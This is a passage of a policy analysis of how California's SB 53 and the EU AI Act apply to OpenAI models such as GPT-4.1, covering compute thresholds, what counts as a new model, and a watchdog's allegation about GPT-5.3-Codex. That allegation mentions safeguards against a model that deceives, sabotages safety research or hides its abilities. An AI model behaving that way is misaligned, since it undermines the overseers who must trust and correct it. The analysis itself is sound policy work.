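N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds, H is each chip's top speed and U is the share of that speed actually used. In a worked example for the H100, the Commission uses 989 trillion operations per second for H and 50% for U. With those values, Epoch's low estimates for GPT-4.5 give 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations and its high ones give 7 × 10²⁶, both above California's threshold. The other method puts GPT-4.5 below the threshold, probably because the model performed worse than its compute would suggest.

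GPT-4.1 may have the opposite problem. It performed well for its price, so its scores could make it look larger than it was.

### Whether GPT-4.1 was a new model

The laws also treat a new model differently from a modified one, and it isn't clear which GPT-4.1 was. On the podcast, the OpenAI researchers said that GPT-4.1 mini and nano were new "pre-trains", meaning that OpenAI had trained them from scratch. They called the full-size GPT-4.1 "a new mid train", which usually means taking a model that has finished its main training run and training it further, often on fresher data. They didn't say which model OpenAI had started from, though GPT-4o is the obvious candidate.

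The AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* instead lists GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as separate base models, partly because they have different knowledge cutoffs, the dates at which models' training data end. But a footnote says that a company could update an old base by training it further on new internet data, and that the paper would call the result a new base too. OpenAI's researchers described a similar process, so the disagreement may be mostly about what to call it.

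If GPT-4.1 was new, only its own training counts towards the thresholds. If it was a continuation of GPT-4o, GPT-4o's training counts as well. The table shows how each case would come out if OpenAI released the model today:

| Rule | If GPT-4.1 is a new model | If it continues GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, more than 10²⁶ | Probably not covered | Probably not covered, but closer to the line |
| AI Act, general-purpose model | Covered, with its own documents due at once | Covered as a version of GPT-4o, with documents due by August 2027 |
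| AI Act, systemic risk above 10²⁵ | Probably covered, on speculative evidence | Very probably covered |
| RAISE Act | Not yet in force | Not yet in force |

California's law applies above a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which GPT-4.1 would not exceed on Epoch's estimates if it was an update of GPT-4o. Epoch puts GPT-4o's training compute between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ operations. It also guessed that OpenAI's other models from that period, mainly updates of GPT-4o, used between 1% and 100% as much compute as GPT-4o itself. If GPT-4.1 was a similar update, the combined total would range from barely above 10²⁵ to exactly 10²⁶. With Epoch's central figure for GPT-4o, the update would have had to use over one and a half times the original compute to exceed the threshold.

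SB 53 probably wouldn't apply to a model like GPT-4.1, but the evidence is too uncertain to settle it. GPT-4o's training compute could fall outside the estimated range, and there is no real estimate for the further training, so only OpenAI can calculate the total properly.

If GPT-4.1 is a continuation of GPT-4o, it more clearly counts as a systemic-risk model under European law, because training GPT-4o alone very likely took more than 10²⁵ operations. But OpenAI would also have longer to comply. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Providers of models that were on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies that deadline to the model's whole lifecycle. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so a version of it released today would get the later deadline,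 while a new model of the same ability would have to comply immediately.

The guidelines have a test for whether a change is large enough to count as a new model, with the threshold at a third of the original model's compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, points out that the test applies when another company modifies a model, not when the original developer updates it. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

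GPT-4.1 itself came out before August 2025, so it has the later deadline on either reading. If OpenAI still offers the model in Europe in August 2027, the company will need to have documented it by then.

GPT-4.1 mini is a separate case because OpenAI described it as a new model. Epoch estimated that training GPT-4o mini took between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations. If GPT-4.1 mini took a similar amount, it would need the ordinary EU documentation but fall below the systemic-risk threshold, even though it matched or beat GPT-4o on OpenAI's tests of intelligence.

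### What happens to the "not a frontier model" argument

Under SB 53, whether GPT-4.1 counted as a frontier model would depend on whether its training used more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI could no longer excuse the model by comparing it with a better one such as o3, and whether it had new modalities would be irrelevant. This threshold is an improvement on April 2025, when OpenAI used the term "frontier" without defining it.

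However, compute is a poor measure of capability. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that new post-training methods could match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. It concluded that OpenAI had very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. It also found that most of the best models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Three times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, well below California's threshold.

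One of their examples is o3, which OpenAI cited as a frontier model when explaining why GPT-4.1 wasn't one. If they are right, o3 would not be a frontier model under SB 53 either.

California's lawmakers wrote in the act that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation, and they told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definition every year, starting by January 2027. More models are also crossing the threshold as companies spend more on training. Epoch AI counted xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model above 10²⁶, and projected about 30 by the start of 2027.

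It is also hard for outsiders to check whether a model passes a fixed compute threshold. SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish their training compute, so if OpenAI released a model without a report, the public couldn't tell whether the model was exempt or OpenAI had broken the law. European regulators can check more easily because a provider whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission within two weeks and disclose the training compute, though the public doesn't necessarily see that figure.

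SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, it requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides that a change is big enough to require a new report. For a company that updates its models every few weeks, this judgement could matter as much as the compute threshold.

In Europe, a provider can accept that its model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute and still argue that it isn't among the most advanced. The Commission has said that this standard will rise as models improve, so OpenAI would have a strong case if it released GPT-4.1 now, when its own latest models are far more capable. But OpenAI would have to prove it. It would need to submit benchmark results and would be well advised to add details such as the model's size and training methods, which it has never published for GPT-4.1. The Commission would decide, and the extra duties would apply until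 it agreed. It doesn't accept good safeguards as a reason to exempt a model.

### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 also requires a large developer to comply with its own safety framework. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was a voluntary policy in April 2025, but OpenAI can now be fined for not following it.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of this in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The case concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on 5 February. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as the company's first launch treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this rating required special safeguards against a model that acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before release.

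OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but said the extra safeguards were needed only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It said it had included a statement in the system card to make this clear.

Whether OpenAI broke the law depends on what the framework meant when OpenAI released the model. The admission of ambiguity helps OpenAI against a charge of misleading the public, since SB 53 excuses statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. It may help less against the main accusation, because the law has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. It is also debatable whether OpenAI could settle the question in a system card. If the statement only explained the existing rule, it was fine. If it materially changed the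 rule, OpenAI had 30 days to publish a revised framework and justify the change.

The claim also assumes that GPT-5.3-Codex used enough compute to be covered. According to Fortune, OpenAI disputed what the framework meant but didn't argue that the model was exempt. The claim remains an allegation, and the attorney general is not publicly known to have sued over the model.

### Whether the laws have changed OpenAI's cards

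SB 53 lets a company report the required information in a system card, so OpenAI didn't need a new kind of document. It also needed to add little to its full system cards. The GPT-4.5 card, published seven months before the law, already covered severe risks and outside assessment.

The law could make more difference to short documents. OpenAI published a few pages on GPT-5.3 Instant in the first half of 2026, with no separate section on severe risks. If that model was a frontier model, or a substantially modified version of one, OpenAI had to publish at least a summary of its risk assessment. The company may have put one in the introduction or decided that the model wasn't covered.

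The GPT-5.3-Codex system card is the clearest sign that what OpenAI writes in these documents can now have legal consequences. OpenAI used the card to explain how it interpreted its own framework, and later relied on that explanation when the Midas Project accused it of breaking the law. Before 2026, a disputed sentence in a system card could embarrass OpenAI but couldn't lead to a fine under SB 53.
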